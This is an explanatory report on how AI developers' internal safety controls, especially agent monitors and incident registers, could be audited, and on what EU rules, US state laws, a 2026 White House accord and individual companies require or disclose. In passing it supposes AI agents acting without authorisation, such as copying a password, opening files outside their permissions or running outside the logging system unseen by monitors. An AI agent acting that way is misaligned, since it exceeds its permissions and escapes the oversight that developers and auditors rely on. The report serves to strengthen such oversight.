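A favourable conclusion about design needs a little more. Under *AS 2201*, a walkthrough that combines inquiry, observation and inspection is ordinarily enough. The auditor follows one item through the process from start to finish, using the same documents and technology as the staff. Following one flagged run from alert to decision would take little time, and it might reveal a problem that can't be found by reading the procedure, such as reviewers being unable to open the files they need.

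For some controls, the main evidence is a document. If a safety framework requires an executive to approve each release, a signed approval is good evidence that the executive approved it, but it does not establish that they read the evaluation results. The PCAOB's example of using inspection to test a control is checking records for evidence of authorisation.

Documents and questions can also bring older tests up to date. When an auditor has tested a control earlier in the year and there is little risk that it has since stopped working, the PCAOB accepts that inquiry alone might be sufficient for the remaining months. This exception would rarely suit an agent monitor, because engineers may replace the model behind it or change its threshold several times a year.

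An auditor must test to conclude that an important control worked throughout a period, or that a record is complete, because desk review does not provide enough evidence for either conclusion. How much testing is necessary depends on the risk. *AS 2201* does not require tests of controls whose failure could not plausibly lead to a material misstatement, and it calls for more evidence as the risk rises. A developer could reasonably rely on documents alone for a control that only duplicates another. If access restrictions prevent an outside auditor from doing the necessary work, *AS 2201* requires the auditor to withdraw or decline to give an opinion.

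### How many reviews to check

An auditor who tests the one-day review must choose how many flagged runs to examine. The IIA asks auditors who sample to record the population, the sample size and whether the results can be projected to the whole population. Its standard does not prescribe a sample size, but auditors can calculate one using elementary probability.

Let *p* be the share of flags that reviewers failed to handle within a day. If the auditor picks one flag at random, the chance that it was handled within a day is 1 − *p*. If the auditor picks *n* flags at random, the chance that all of them were handled in time is approximately (1 − *p*)^*n*.

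Suppose the true failure rate is 5%. A random sample of 10 flags would contain no failures about 60% of the time (0.95^10 ≈ 0.60). That probability drops to 28% for 25 flags and just under 5% for 59. An auditor who checks 59 random flags and finds no failures can therefore rule out a failure rate of 5% or more at 95% confidence.

The same calculation gives the sample sizes for other failure rates:

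| Failure rate to rule out at 95% confidence | Flags to check, if none is a failure |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

The required sample size is roughly 3 divided by the failure rate. Reducing the rate tenfold makes the sample about ten times as large, so controls that must almost never fail require very large samples.

These figures hold only if the auditor finds no failures. A plan that tolerates one failure needs 93 flags, rather than 59, to rule out a 5% failure rate. An auditor who checks 59, finds one late review and describes it as an isolated lapse has less assurance than planned. According to the PCAOB, a control can be effective without working every time, but a safety auditor should be slower than an accountant to accept an exception, because a single unread flag might concern the one run in which an agent copied a password.

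The sample must also be random. If the safety team chooses the 59 files, the calculation is invalid, because the team may pick its best work. The auditor may have good reason to pick particular files, such as the flags with the highest suspicion scores or those from a holiday weekend, and this may be the quickest way to find a problem. But under *AS 1105*, the auditor can't project results from such a selection to the rest of the population.

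The auditor may not need a sample to check timing, because software can compare the two timestamps on every flag. The PCAOB lists automated procedures among the situations where auditors might test the entire population. He can then use a sample to check whether the reviewer made the right decision, which requires somebody to read the run.

### Finding what the register leaves out

A sample of flags can reveal late or careless reviews. Finding incidents that nobody recorded requires the auditor to begin with a different record.

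Suppose a developer's agents complete 10,000 runs in a quarter and do something unauthorised in 100 of them, but the incident register lists only 60 of these. An auditor compares every entry in the register with the logs and finds no errors. Further reading of the register would not reveal the other 40 incidents.

The PCAOB treats existence and completeness as separate claims, and notes that the relevance of evidence depends partly on whether the auditor is testing for overstatement or understatement. Tracing incidents from the register to the log checks whether they happened. To check whether the register is complete, the auditor must instead choose runs from the full log and look for the unauthorised ones in the register.

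The 40 missing incidents make up 0.4% of all runs. If the auditor reads 300 runs chosen at random, the chance that he misses all 40 is about 0.996^300, or 30%, so he has about a 70% chance of including at least one. By the same approximation, he needs about 750 runs to raise that to 95%. The exact number is around 720, because he won't draw the same run twice.

The smaller sample could also falsely reassure the auditor. A random sample of 300 contains three unauthorised runs on average. About a quarter of the time, he will find at least one unauthorised run in the sample and see that staff recorded every one he found, even though the register omits 40% of all unauthorised runs.

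One omission proves that the register is incomplete, but gives only a rough idea of how much is missing. The auditor should find out why staff left the incident out. If they record only incidents that the monitor flagged, he can concentrate on unflagged runs. If software can recognise this kind of incident, such as an agent opening a file outside its permissions, he can search all 10,000 runs for it.

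These probabilities hold only if the auditor recognises an unauthorised run when he reads it. This may be hard if the run is hundreds of steps long and the agent had permission for most of them. If he recognises only half of the bad runs he reads, his chance of finding an omission in a sample of 300 runs drops from about 70% to 45%, and he would need to read roughly 1,500 to reach 95%.

The log must also be complete. An agent started outside the logging system appears in neither the log nor the register, so sampling the log will not reveal it. The auditor could compare the log with an independent record, such as the cloud provider's records of the company's computing usage, and look for usage beyond that of the logged runs.

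## What do laws, codes and pledges require developers to set up?

Neither the IIA nor the PCAOB has the authority to make an AI developer audit its safety controls. Since 2025, governments have begun to write their own rules, mostly about what developers must publish. The European Union's code of practice for AI models lists an internal audit function as one way to comply. From 2028, Illinois will require annual audits by outsiders. In September 2026, six American companies promised at the White House to set up internal and outside checks, but they face no specific penalty if they don't.

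### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act imposes extra duties on providers of the most advanced general-purpose models, which it classes as posing "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses such risk if training it took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way to show compliance, and its Safety and Security chapter covers the systemic-risk duties. The chairs who led the drafting assumed that these duties would apply to only 5 to 15 companies, according to their statement in the Future of Life Institute's copy of the text, *Safety & Security Chapter*.

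The duties took effect on August 2, 2025. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that the European Commission could enforce them only from August 2, 2026, by requesting information, seeking access to models or recalling models. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta refused to sign, claiming that the Code restricts innovation, but Euronews (2025) notes that the AI Act still binds it. Meta can therefore comply in another way, and it has not promised to follow the Code's rules on internal checking.

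Those rules are in Commitment 8. Measure 8.1 divides responsibility for systemic risk into four parts, which closely match the three lines model with the board above it.

| Responsibility | Who would hold it | Place in the three lines model |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | A board committee or another independent body | The board |
| Ownership | Executives who run research or products | First line |
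| Support and monitoring | An executive, such as a chief risk officer, who does not run research or products | Second line |
| Assurance | A chief audit executive, a head of internal audit or a sub-committee, with support from an internal audit function "or equivalent" | Third line |

A signatory that adopts this arrangement is presumed to have fulfilled the measure, but it may organise itself differently. Signatories must give the board some internal assurance. The Code lists an internal audit function as one of the places to assign that work, but only "if available". At a small or medium-sized company, the board can assess the safety measures itself from time to time. The Code leaves open how an internal audit function would operate, so Gomez and colleagues wrote their analysis of internal audit partly to inform guidance on Commitment 8.

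The Code has a firmer rule on independence for the second line than for the third. An executive who monitors risk must not also be responsible for research or product development. The Code has no such rule for the person who provides assurance, and it does not define what counts as "equivalent" to internal audit. A developer might give the job to the chief risk officer's deputy, who would then assess their own boss's work. Measure 8.3 mentions "sufficient independence" for staff who assess risks, but only as an example of a healthy risk culture. A board that wants an independent auditor would have to write the protections into a charter itself.

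Measure 8.2 is more useful to an auditor who wants to test, because it requires that everyone with a responsibility under Measure 8.1 receive resources that include staff, money, access to information and computing power. Repeating an evaluation may take a great deal of computing power, while reading reports takes hardly any. The Code requires only that the amounts be "appropriate" for the risks, so the auditor still has to make a case to the board.

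### What the Code requires developers to test

Assurance under the Code concerns the "adequacy" of a developer's processes and measures, which on its own might mean only that they look sensible on paper. Signatories must also assess their own safety frameworks, and here the Code separates adequacy from adherence. They must do this at least every 12 months once a model is on the market, and sooner if, for example, a serious incident suggests that the framework is failing. For adequacy, they assess whether the framework's processes suit the risks, which is close to design effectiveness. For adherence, they list every instance in which they failed to follow the framework, with the reasons, and plan remedies if there is a risk of further lapses.

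The Code does not specify who does this assessment. A safety team could list its own lapses from memory and the incident register, but would then miss whatever the register omits. Internal auditors could do better by starting from the logs, but the Code does not require developers to use internal auditors.

Evaluators, not auditors, do most of the testing the Code requires. Before launching a model, signatories must test its capabilities and how well its safeguards withstand attack, including jailbreaking, in which a user tricks the model into ignoring its safeguards. The evaluation teams must have adequate access, which may include past test results and a version of the model with the fewest safeguards. The Code gives 20 business days as an appropriate period for most evaluations.

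Outside evaluators must also test the model, with two exceptions. A developer may skip outside testing if the model is similar to, or safer than, one it has already assessed. It may also proceed without outside testing if it searched early for qualified evaluators and failed to appoint any, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty in its decision. The Code defines an independent outsider as someone with no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer. A small evaluation firm that earned most of its income from one AI company would have trouble meeting that definition.

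For security, the Code calls for outside reviews only where the developer's own expertise is inadequate. It also calls for frequent red-teaming and periodic tests of staff integrity, as far as the risks warrant them. A developer that deviates from these measures must achieve the same objectives in another way.

The Commission's AI Office, which supervises these models, receives the results mainly through the developer's own Model Report. The report must include at least five randomly chosen examples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, to help the reader interpret the results. Five examples are a weak check on the scoring, because even if the program that marks the answers were wrong 45% of the time, a random sample of five would contain no errors about 5% of the time (0.55^5 ≈ 0.05). The AI Office can ask for a larger sample, and an internal auditor with access to the evaluation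 records could draw one directly.

### California, New York and Illinois

Three American states have laws on the largest AI developers. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. New York's amended RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, both take effect on January 1, 2027. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine says in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) that the three laws share a template. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, all three require large developers to adopt a safety framework, publish transparency reports, report critical safety incidents to state regulators and file disclosure statements.

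The enacted text from the Illinois General Assembly defines a large developer as one whose revenue, combined with that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. An earlier version of the bill defined a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including those used in later rounds of training. That threshold is ten times the EU's.

The state laws require less internal checking than the EU Code. Under SB 53, a developer's framework must describe the internal governance practices that ensure the developer carries out its own safety processes. According to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, an Illinois framework must also address internal governance, along with outside evaluations and the risks of using models inside the company. A developer could satisfy this part of the law by describing a safety committee and its chain of command, without having auditors who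 report to the board or testing any of the governance it describes.

Developers are nevertheless legally required to comply with the frameworks they publish. If a framework states that internal auditors will test the agent monitor every quarter and the auditors skip two quarters, the developer has broken a legal duty. This gives outsiders something to enforce, but it also gives the company's lawyers a reason to delete the commitment before publication, since promising only to "review safeguards periodically" carries much less risk.

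### Annual audits in Illinois

Illinois goes further by requiring large developers to undergo an independent outside audit every year from January 1, 2028. The law firm Cooley contrasts this with laws that rely on developers' own documents and self-reported compliance (*Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation*, 2026). California and New York have no similar requirement (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026).

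Illinois law is less clear about whether a desk review would be enough. It requires audits "consistent with generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", as quoted in Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. In American accounting, "generally accepted auditing standards" are the rules for auditing financial statements, and AI safety has no equivalent. An auditor who applied accounting's approach to evidence couldn't conclude that a safeguard works just by questioning the people who run it, but one who relied on whatever AI companies currently regard as best practice might do much less.

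What the audit covers also affects how much testing it needs. Latham & Watkins calls it a compliance audit, while Crowell & Moring describes it as examining models' risks and the measures against them. Documents can show that a developer published its framework and updated it on time, but an auditor who must judge the safeguards has to test them.

The first audits may cover only a short period, because the Illinois duty to have a framework also begins on January 1, 2028. An auditor who arrived that spring could judge the framework's design but would have only a few months of compliance with the Illinois law to review. Developers that already have a framework under California's law could supply a longer history. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) advises companies to use the time before 2028 to work out how their compliance programmes for the three states could fit together.

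Internal auditors could be part of that preparation, even though the law doesn't require them. If they test the agent monitor throughout 2027 and keep good records, the outside auditor will have results to retest. A developer without internal auditors may find in 2028 that nobody kept the evidence. Illinois also strengthens internal whistleblower reporting, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. If the company lets auditors see those reports, they have another way to learn of incidents missing from the register.

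### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, President Donald Trump and senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new term for AI. The two-page document also has the title "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Amazon and Microsoft, which both signed the EU Code, are not among the signatories. The Accord commits each company to four things, which The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes:

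- **Internal controls.** The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as their developers want) during training and deployment, and ensures that they do not break into computer systems.
- **An internal team.** The company gives this team the authority to make sure that "all of the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended". The team must also see that faults get fixed.
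- **An outside auditor or evaluator.** This independent party assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection are operating as intended.
- **A board committee.** Independent directors receive reports from the teams that run the controls and from "the internal and external auditors and evaluators". They also ensure that the company fixes any problems.

In auditing, "operating as intended" describes operating effectiveness. Taken literally, it requires both the internal team and the outside auditor to go beyond a desk review and look at logs, try out controls or repeat some of the work. But the signatories did not agree on a testing method or a common auditor, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes, so a company could call a set of interviews an assessment.

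The phrase also leaves out design effectiveness. Suppose a developer intends its monitor to cover only the agents that write code, and the monitor does so perfectly. It is operating as intended even if the developer's research agents are not monitored. The companies promised "robust" controls, but the Accord does not explicitly ask the internal team or the outside auditor to judge whether the controls are robust. A good auditor would point out the gap in coverage anyway, but a company that wanted a clean report could answer that research agents were outside the monitor's intended scope.

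The Accord also requires the internal team to cover "all" controls, which would be a huge job at a company with thousands of agents and frequent releases. Internal auditors normally concentrate on the highest risks and tell the board what they omit. Under the Accord, the team would probably test the important controls and rely on reports from the operators of the rest. The board committee should know which method led to each conclusion, but the Accord does not require the team to disclose this.

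### Is the internal team second line or third?

The signatories' wording supports both readings. The board committee is to hear from "internal" as well as external auditors, and only the internal team fits the first description. That team can also report to the board, as internal auditors need to. If the team counts as internal audit, the Accord asks each company for a third line.

But the internal team must also ensure that the company fixes any issues, which sounds like a job for management. Under the IIA's Standards, the chief audit executive escalates an unacceptable risk but is not responsible for resolving it. The Accord also uses the word "independent" for the outside auditor and the board committee but not for the internal team. A company could therefore put the team under its head of safety without violating the Accord's wording.

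The difference would become clear after the first serious finding, such as the monitor missing agents launched overnight. The team is acting as internal audit if it reports the problem to the engineers, checks the repair a month later and tells the board when nothing has changed. If it instead chooses the repair and orders the engineers to install it, it has taken over part of their managers' job and will be reviewing its own decision when it next tests the monitor.

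The safest arrangement is for a second-line safety team to press the engineers to fix faults and for a separate team of internal auditors to test the controls and check the repairs. The board committee also has a duty to ensure that faults are fixed, so when the auditors refer an unresolved problem to the directors, someone is still responsible for it. If a small developer combines the teams to save money, its board will need someone else to check the combined team's repairs.

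### What is an unenforceable promise worth?

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, called the Accord "a significant positive step" in a post carried by The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. He signed it, so he has an obvious interest in praising it. Still, Schuett found no public sign in 2023 that any of the leading developers had an internal audit function. Directors at six companies can now ask where the promised team is, whom it reports to and what it has tested, and their chief executives can't easily reply that such checks are unnecessary.

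Trump called the agreement morally binding, but it creates no new regulatory requirements, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The four commitments also have no deadlines, so a company that has not appointed its team can say it is still recruiting.

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, thinks the pledge has more force. Its October 2026 article *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* suggests that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, could punish companies that break public promises. Cato also expects audits to help courts tell recklessness from an accident. FTC enforcement could work against a company that never hired an outside auditor. It would be harder to use against one that hired a friendly firm for a narrow assignment, because the company could say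 that it had kept its promise.

Avani Desai (2026), who runs the assessment firm Schellman, similarly criticises the signatories in *Schellman CEO* for not defining who is qualified to audit them, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. One developer could commission a rigorous examination and another a superficial one, and both could claim to have kept the same commitment. Schellman sells accredited AI assurance, so Desai would benefit from the stricter qualifications she recommends, but her description of the gap is correct. Cato sees an advantage in letting developers choose auditors who have no government licence, because this avoids the usual problems of state licensing. That freedom is tolerable if readers can see who did the audit and what it covered, but the Accord does not require companies to publish either.

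The signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and acknowledged that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time. On November 6, Desai was still calling for basic rules on auditors' qualifications and conflicts of interest. She also reported that the AICPA and AIUC, the organisation behind a certification for AI agents, had announced a joint service that pairs a SOC 2 examination with technical tests of agents. The service includes quarterly retesting, which would suit safeguards that change several times a year better than an annual visit would. A developer could use it to help meet its promise of an outside assessment, but would still need to check whether the tests covered the agents on its own internal network.

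## Who audits safety inside AI developers today?

Public documents only partly show who checks safety inside AI developers. Anthropic has an internal audit team and OpenAI is building one, but neither the governance rules in Anthropic's safety policy nor OpenAI's main public compliance document assigns those auditors to check safety measures. The people who do check them mostly belong to the second line, because they also set the rules or help executives decide whether to release a model.

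Most developers appear to have disclosed no internal safety audit, but some may still conduct them. A company may keep its audit charter private. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for example, is a public summary of a document that OpenAI wrote to comply with the EU Code, and the full version could name a chief audit executive whom the summary omits. Job advertisements are also limited evidence, because they describe the work a company wants done, which may differ from what its existing staff do.

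### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's voluntary safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect on July 8. One employee, the Responsible Scaling Officer, is responsible for carrying it out. The officer approves decisions to develop or release models, reviews major contracts, interprets the policy and receives reports of violations. Anthropic's own experts draft its risk reports, and colleagues comment on them. The officer and the chief executive then decide whether the assessment is adequate.

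The officer belongs in the second line and has considerable management power. An auditor with the same duties would be reviewing decisions he had approved himself. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees separate from the board, normally receive a risk report after the two executives have approved it. Their approval is needed only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic's models add relatively little to the risk from other companies' models.

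Staff can report possible breaches of the policy anonymously or by name, and can choose between the officer and at least one executive who does not report to the officer. If the complaint is about the officer, at least one recipient must be a director. Anthropic promises to investigate promptly, protect the employee from retaliation and update the board every quarter on all these reports, including any it could not substantiate.

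This gives directors some information from outside the usual chain of command, but only about problems that an employee has noticed and is willing to raise. If the agent monitor misses a hundred runs overnight, for example, no one will report it unless an employee notices. The officer is also responsible for addressing these reports, so a complaint about a release could go to the person who approved it.

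Anthropic also promises to "regularly conduct an internal review" of how it implements the policy. It does not specify who conducts the review, what method they use or who receives the results, so internal auditors could sample the logs, or the officer's own staff could go through a checklist. About once a year, a third party is to check whether Anthropic followed the policy's main procedures. That review covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so the reviewer could confirm that risk reports came out every three to six months without judging whether they were right.

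Anthropic relies partly on its own employees to catch mistakes. At least 200 of them are to receive an unredacted copy of each final risk report, and the company notes that they can object if the public version leaves out too much. A report with 200 informed readers is harder to falsify than one that only a few executives see. But most of those readers will only review the report, without testing anything themselves.

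Anthropic also plans to collect central logs of all critical AI development work and have AI search them for security threats and worrying behaviour by people or models. It calls this plan "eyes on everything". The logs would give an auditor a complete record of that work to sample from. The governance rules don't give internal auditors access to the logs, though an audit charter might.

### Anthropic's assurance and audit teams

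Anthropic has advertised jobs in all three lines. In the first line, which does the work that others should check, it has sought a programme manager to put the Responsible Scaling Policy's security requirements into practice, for example by hardening computing clusters, while weighing security against the speed of research.

Security controls assurance is a second-line job. In July 2026, Anthropic advertised for someone to define what the company's controls must achieve, work with engineers as they build them, and validate that the finished controls meet the requirements. The validation may well involve direct testing. Anthropic describes the compliance and risk system around this job as an "independent risk advisor". The team may be independent of the engineers, but it would be checking controls against its own requirements, so it would be badly placed to notice a gap in those requirements.

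The standards in that advertisement, such as SOC 2 and HIPAA (the American law on health data), mainly concern information security and privacy. However, Anthropic says in a related advertisement that the wider security compliance team also turns the company's voluntary obligations into controls. The team's work may therefore include the Responsible Scaling Policy.

Anthropic's Integrity & Compliance department, which covers privacy, regulatory and corporate compliance, also has a testing programme. According to another job advertisement, *Compliance Governance & Oversight Lead*, the lead will test whether controls are "operating as intended", a phrase the White House Accord also uses. The lead will report to the head of the department and let Internal Audit see the results. Because the lead also owns the compliance policies, this is a second-line job.

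The Internal Audit team is Anthropic's third line, and its advertised posts concern financial reporting. Under section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, or SOX, listed American companies must assess their controls over financial reporting. Anthropic is preparing for a stock-market listing, so it has an obvious reason to start with financial reporting. The advertised *Head of IT SOX* will test the computer controls behind the accounts, such as limits on who can change the accounting software, and will report to the Head of Internal Audit and keep the board and its audit committee informed. The advertisement doesn't mention the Responsible Scaling Policy or dangerous-capability evaluations.

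The same person will also design and implement some of the controls, which is management's work, so under the IIA's rules someone else would have to audit them. The more junior job in Anthropic's *Senior Manager, IT SOX* involves working with the "first and second lines of defense" to set up controls, so Anthropic evidently regards the team as a third line, even though it gives them some first-line tasks. A young company often has to combine these roles, but doing so would be a bad precedent for auditing a safeguard against serious harm.

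There is one sign that Anthropic's internal auditors deal with AI agents. The security assurance lead is to define controls for "autonomous AI operators" with several teams, including Internal Audit. The auditors would need to take this advisory role into account if they later audited those controls.

Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing Team, which Schuett recommended as a template for technically skilled auditors, comes closer to direct testing of models. The policy's governance rules do not mention the team or give it a reporting line to the board, so it is safer to count the team as part of the second line of defense.

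Anthropic defends its approach by arguing that good practice is still developing. It calls outside review of its risk reports an experiment because there are no well-established organisations or procedures for it. Anthropic also supported California's SB 53, saying that the law stops developers from quietly abandoning their transparency practices, and it wants future rules to avoid requiring technical methods that may soon be out of date. It keeps a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for its legal duties, while its Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary and can go further. This argument for flexibility is a good reason not to prescribe a particular test of a model, but a weaker reason to leave the internal reviewer unnamed, since a company can change its tests without changing who reports the results to the board.

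### OpenAI's advisers and board committees

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a panel of staff from across the company, reviews evidence about a model's dangers and recommends safeguards. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, described how the group handled GPT-5. OpenAI compiled internal and outside test results into a Capabilities Report. Based on that report, the group concluded that the model's reasoning version had reached the "High" threshold and needed strong safeguards before release. After outside red-teamers had tried to defeat those safeguards, the Preparedness team described them in a second report.

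The group therefore works largely from other people's reports, although it can ask outside experts for their opinion. It is in the second line because it advises executives on whether to release a model, and they can reject its advice. OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), a set of answers to an international questionnaire, describes a similar review by senior leaders from different departments before major launches. These leaders know the models well, but some may also be responsible for getting the product out.

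The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board sits above the three lines. According to the Future of Life Institute, the committee can reverse a launch decision or require a different course of action. A separate board at OpenAI Ireland oversees the most serious risks for the purposes of EU law. These directors have real authority, but the Frontier Governance Framework does not name an internal auditor to tell them whether the reports they receive are accurate.

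OpenAI (2026) published the framework on May 28 to explain how it complies with Californian and EU rules. Its older Preparedness Framework remains the basis for managing the most serious risks and can go beyond the law. In the new framework, OpenAI promises "ongoing legal and compliance reviews" of whether its risk managers follow it, and an assessment of the framework itself at least every 12 months. If OpenAI finds that it has departed from the EU Code, it will draft and carry out a plan to correct this.

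Legal and compliance reviews are second-line work. OpenAI's legal department also manages changes to the framework, so it would be judging its own document if it carried out the annual assessment. The company doesn't specify who the assessors will be, or whether they will examine logs or just question the safety teams. It gives more detail about its security checks, which include red-teaming, attempts to break into its systems, and SOC 2 Type II audits by outsiders.

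In its 2025 questionnaire, OpenAI also said that it reviews incident records "as part of internal audits". It mentioned these audits alongside evidence for ISO 27001, an information-security standard that requires certified companies to conduct internal audits of their security management. The audits may never have covered an incident in which a model evaded its safeguards, so they are not clear evidence of the function that Schuett could not find in 2023.

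### The dispute over OpenAI's Preparedness team

OpenAI's Preparedness team assessed whether the company's models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain those risks. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) repeated the report and later added a denial from an OpenAI spokesperson, who told TNW on August 18, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The company said its research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement report to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. The Financial Times had not withdrawn its story, and TNW admitted it should have asked OpenAI for comment before publishing.

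TNW notes that nobody disputes that senior staff in existing teams are now responsible for areas such as biological and cyber risk. The two accounts differ on whether those people still make up a Preparedness team. Dylan Scandinaro, who had run the team since February, moved to work on the implications of AI that improves itself. TNW does not name a successor, but OpenAI's May framework lists a Head of Preparedness among the people who can propose changes to it.

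Where these specialists work matters more to an auditor than what OpenAI calls them. Preparedness was not a third line even before the change, because it prepared some of the evidence executives used to make decisions. If its specialists now work in the teams that build the models, they have moved closer to the first line. TNW makes a fair argument for such a move, that people near the engineering may understand a risk better and that warnings sent to a central team may not be acted on. TNW also points out that OpenAI slowed work on its next model in August because of the model's cyber capabilities, so something in its process could still stop a launch.

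The drawback is that specialists who share a manager and a deadline with the engineers may find it harder to challenge them. Jain may challenge the engineers herself, since the specialists report to her, but she is a manager too. OpenAI's board needs an internal auditor more than it did before, because there are fewer people outside the product teams to object.

### OpenAI's new Audit Team

OpenAI is recruiting for an internal audit function that it says it is building "from the ground up". The advertised post closest to safety is *Cybersecurity & Technology Audit Leader* (undated). This auditor will cover cybersecurity, software development and AI, including model governance, monitoring and human oversight. The auditor will also assess whether controls work in areas such as system logs, access rights and code repositories. This would be direct testing if the auditor examines them first-hand.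 OpenAI describes the team as an independent assurance provider and expects it to report to executives, regulators and the board, so it belongs in the third line.

This team could become an internal safety audit function, but OpenAI doesn't say that it intends this in the advertisement, which doesn't mention the Preparedness Framework, the Safety Advisory Group or tests for dangerous capabilities. "Model governance" could cover models that can attack computer networks, or only internal tools such as a payroll department's chatbot. OpenAI asks for at least 12 years of experience in fields such as security and technology audit, but will accept an ability to learn quickly about AI risks instead of existing knowledge of them. Someone with that background could immediately check who has access to a model's weights, but would need help to judge whether a test for biological risks was sound.

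The second post, OpenAI's *Operations & Compliance Audit Leader*, mostly covers areas such as accounting, tax and payroll. It also covers compliance programmes, so this auditor might check whether OpenAI follows its own Frontier Governance Framework. The advertisements do not give the team's planned size.

OpenAI lists both jobs under Finance. This may only be a category on its recruitment site, but if the head of audit reports to the chief financial officer, the board should ask why, since the IIA would prefer that the role report to the chief executive. Both jobs also come with equity, which would give these auditors a conflict of interest that cash pay reduces. OpenAI wants the team to be independent but also a "trusted advisor" that helps the business innovate without "unnecessary barriers". Auditors elsewhere make similar promises to the managers they review, but the head of this team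 will need the board's support to insist on necessary barriers.

### The Future of Life Institute's comparisons

There is less first-hand evidence about the other developers, so the Future of Life Institute's surveys are especially useful. In 2025 the institute compared companies' published frameworks with the part of the EU Code that provides for a chief audit executive or head of internal audit. For its *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven outside experts graded nine companies on evidence up to June 3, 2026.

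| Developer | Audit provisions in 2025 | Comment or recommendation in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Audits of the security programme, with findings for management | Praised for committing to third-party audits |
| OpenAI | Regular outside audits of security controls | Stop leaders from overriding the Safety Advisory Group |
| Google DeepMind | Auditing only as an example of a safeguard | Set up an independent audit and appoint an executive risk officer |
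| Meta | None mentioned | Establish ways to audit the safety framework |
| xAI | None mentioned | Build a substantial safety team |
| DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud | No public safety framework found | Publish a framework and governance structure |

In 2025, even the strongest provisions were about security. Anthropic's policy at the time recommended checking a sample of security controls to see whether they worked, which is a test of operating effectiveness. But the findings went to management, so this was not internal audit in the strict sense. In its current policy, Anthropic promises to maintain or improve on those protections, though the policy's governance rules don't mention sampling.

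The 2026 panel found that developers had published fuller frameworks, but that these sometimes still lacked "genuinely independent audits" and clear authority for decisions. It gave Anthropic a B for governance and accountability, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C-, Meta a D+ and xAI an F. These grades are a poor measure of internal audit, because three of the four indicators concern whistleblowing and the fourth concerns the company's structure and mandate. The index also came out too early to cover Anthropic's latest policy, the changes to OpenAI's Preparedness team or the White House Accord.

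The recommendation for OpenAI would strengthen its second line by preventing executives from overruling the Safety Advisory Group. But the group would then be making the decisions, so OpenAI would still need someone else to audit them.

### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet, are both listed on the stock market. Gomez and colleagues describe internal audit as standard in listed firms, so both companies very likely have internal auditors. On the Future of Life Institute's reading, neither company has made clear in its safety framework whether those auditors examine AI safety.

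Google DeepMind relies on several councils. According to the Future of Life Institute, under an earlier version of the company's framework, bodies such as its Responsibility and Safety Council would approve the company's response when a model reached an alert threshold. Its AGI Safety Council would periodically review how the company carried out the framework. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI with broadly human-level abilities.) These councils are second line because they approve plans on management's behalf. The AGI Safety Council could also approve responses, so it might have reviewed its own decisions.

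The company has since extended its framework to cover manipulation, misaligned models and the risks of using models internally. But in 2026 the Future of Life Institute still could not tell which internal body could halt a launch independently of the executives. An independent auditor would need a board or committee with that power, though the auditor would not need the power itself.

The Institute found in 2025 that a team at Meta assessed the risk remaining after safeguards, and that research and product teams reviewed the results. A multidisciplinary group joined when necessary, and an unspecified "leadership team" then decided whether to release the model. The product teams are first line because they are reviewing risks in something they want to launch, and the multidisciplinary group is probably second line. Meta argued that publishing its models and research lets outside experts assess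 them independently. Downloading a model does help outsiders test its abilities, but it doesn't let them check Meta's incident register or see how its staff use unreleased models.

xAI assigned each risk to an owner, who was also responsible for reducing it. That is the first line, and the Future of Life Institute could not identify a body that monitored or oversaw the owners. The company said that it intended to publish information on whether it was following its framework and to make it available to third-party reviewers. It also argued that a model's benefits may outweigh the risks that a particular benchmark identifies.

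By June 2026 the Institute's panel had found "no evidence of a meaningful safety team" at xAI. xAI did not return the Institute's survey, so it may have staff and checks that the panel didn't know about. The company has since promised an internal team under the White House Accord.

### The main Chinese developers

Even less is public about internal checks at Chinese companies. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists 12 developers with published policies on severe risks from advanced models, none of them Chinese. That list predates Anthropic's current policy, but in 2026 the Future of Life Institute still found no published safety framework from DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud.

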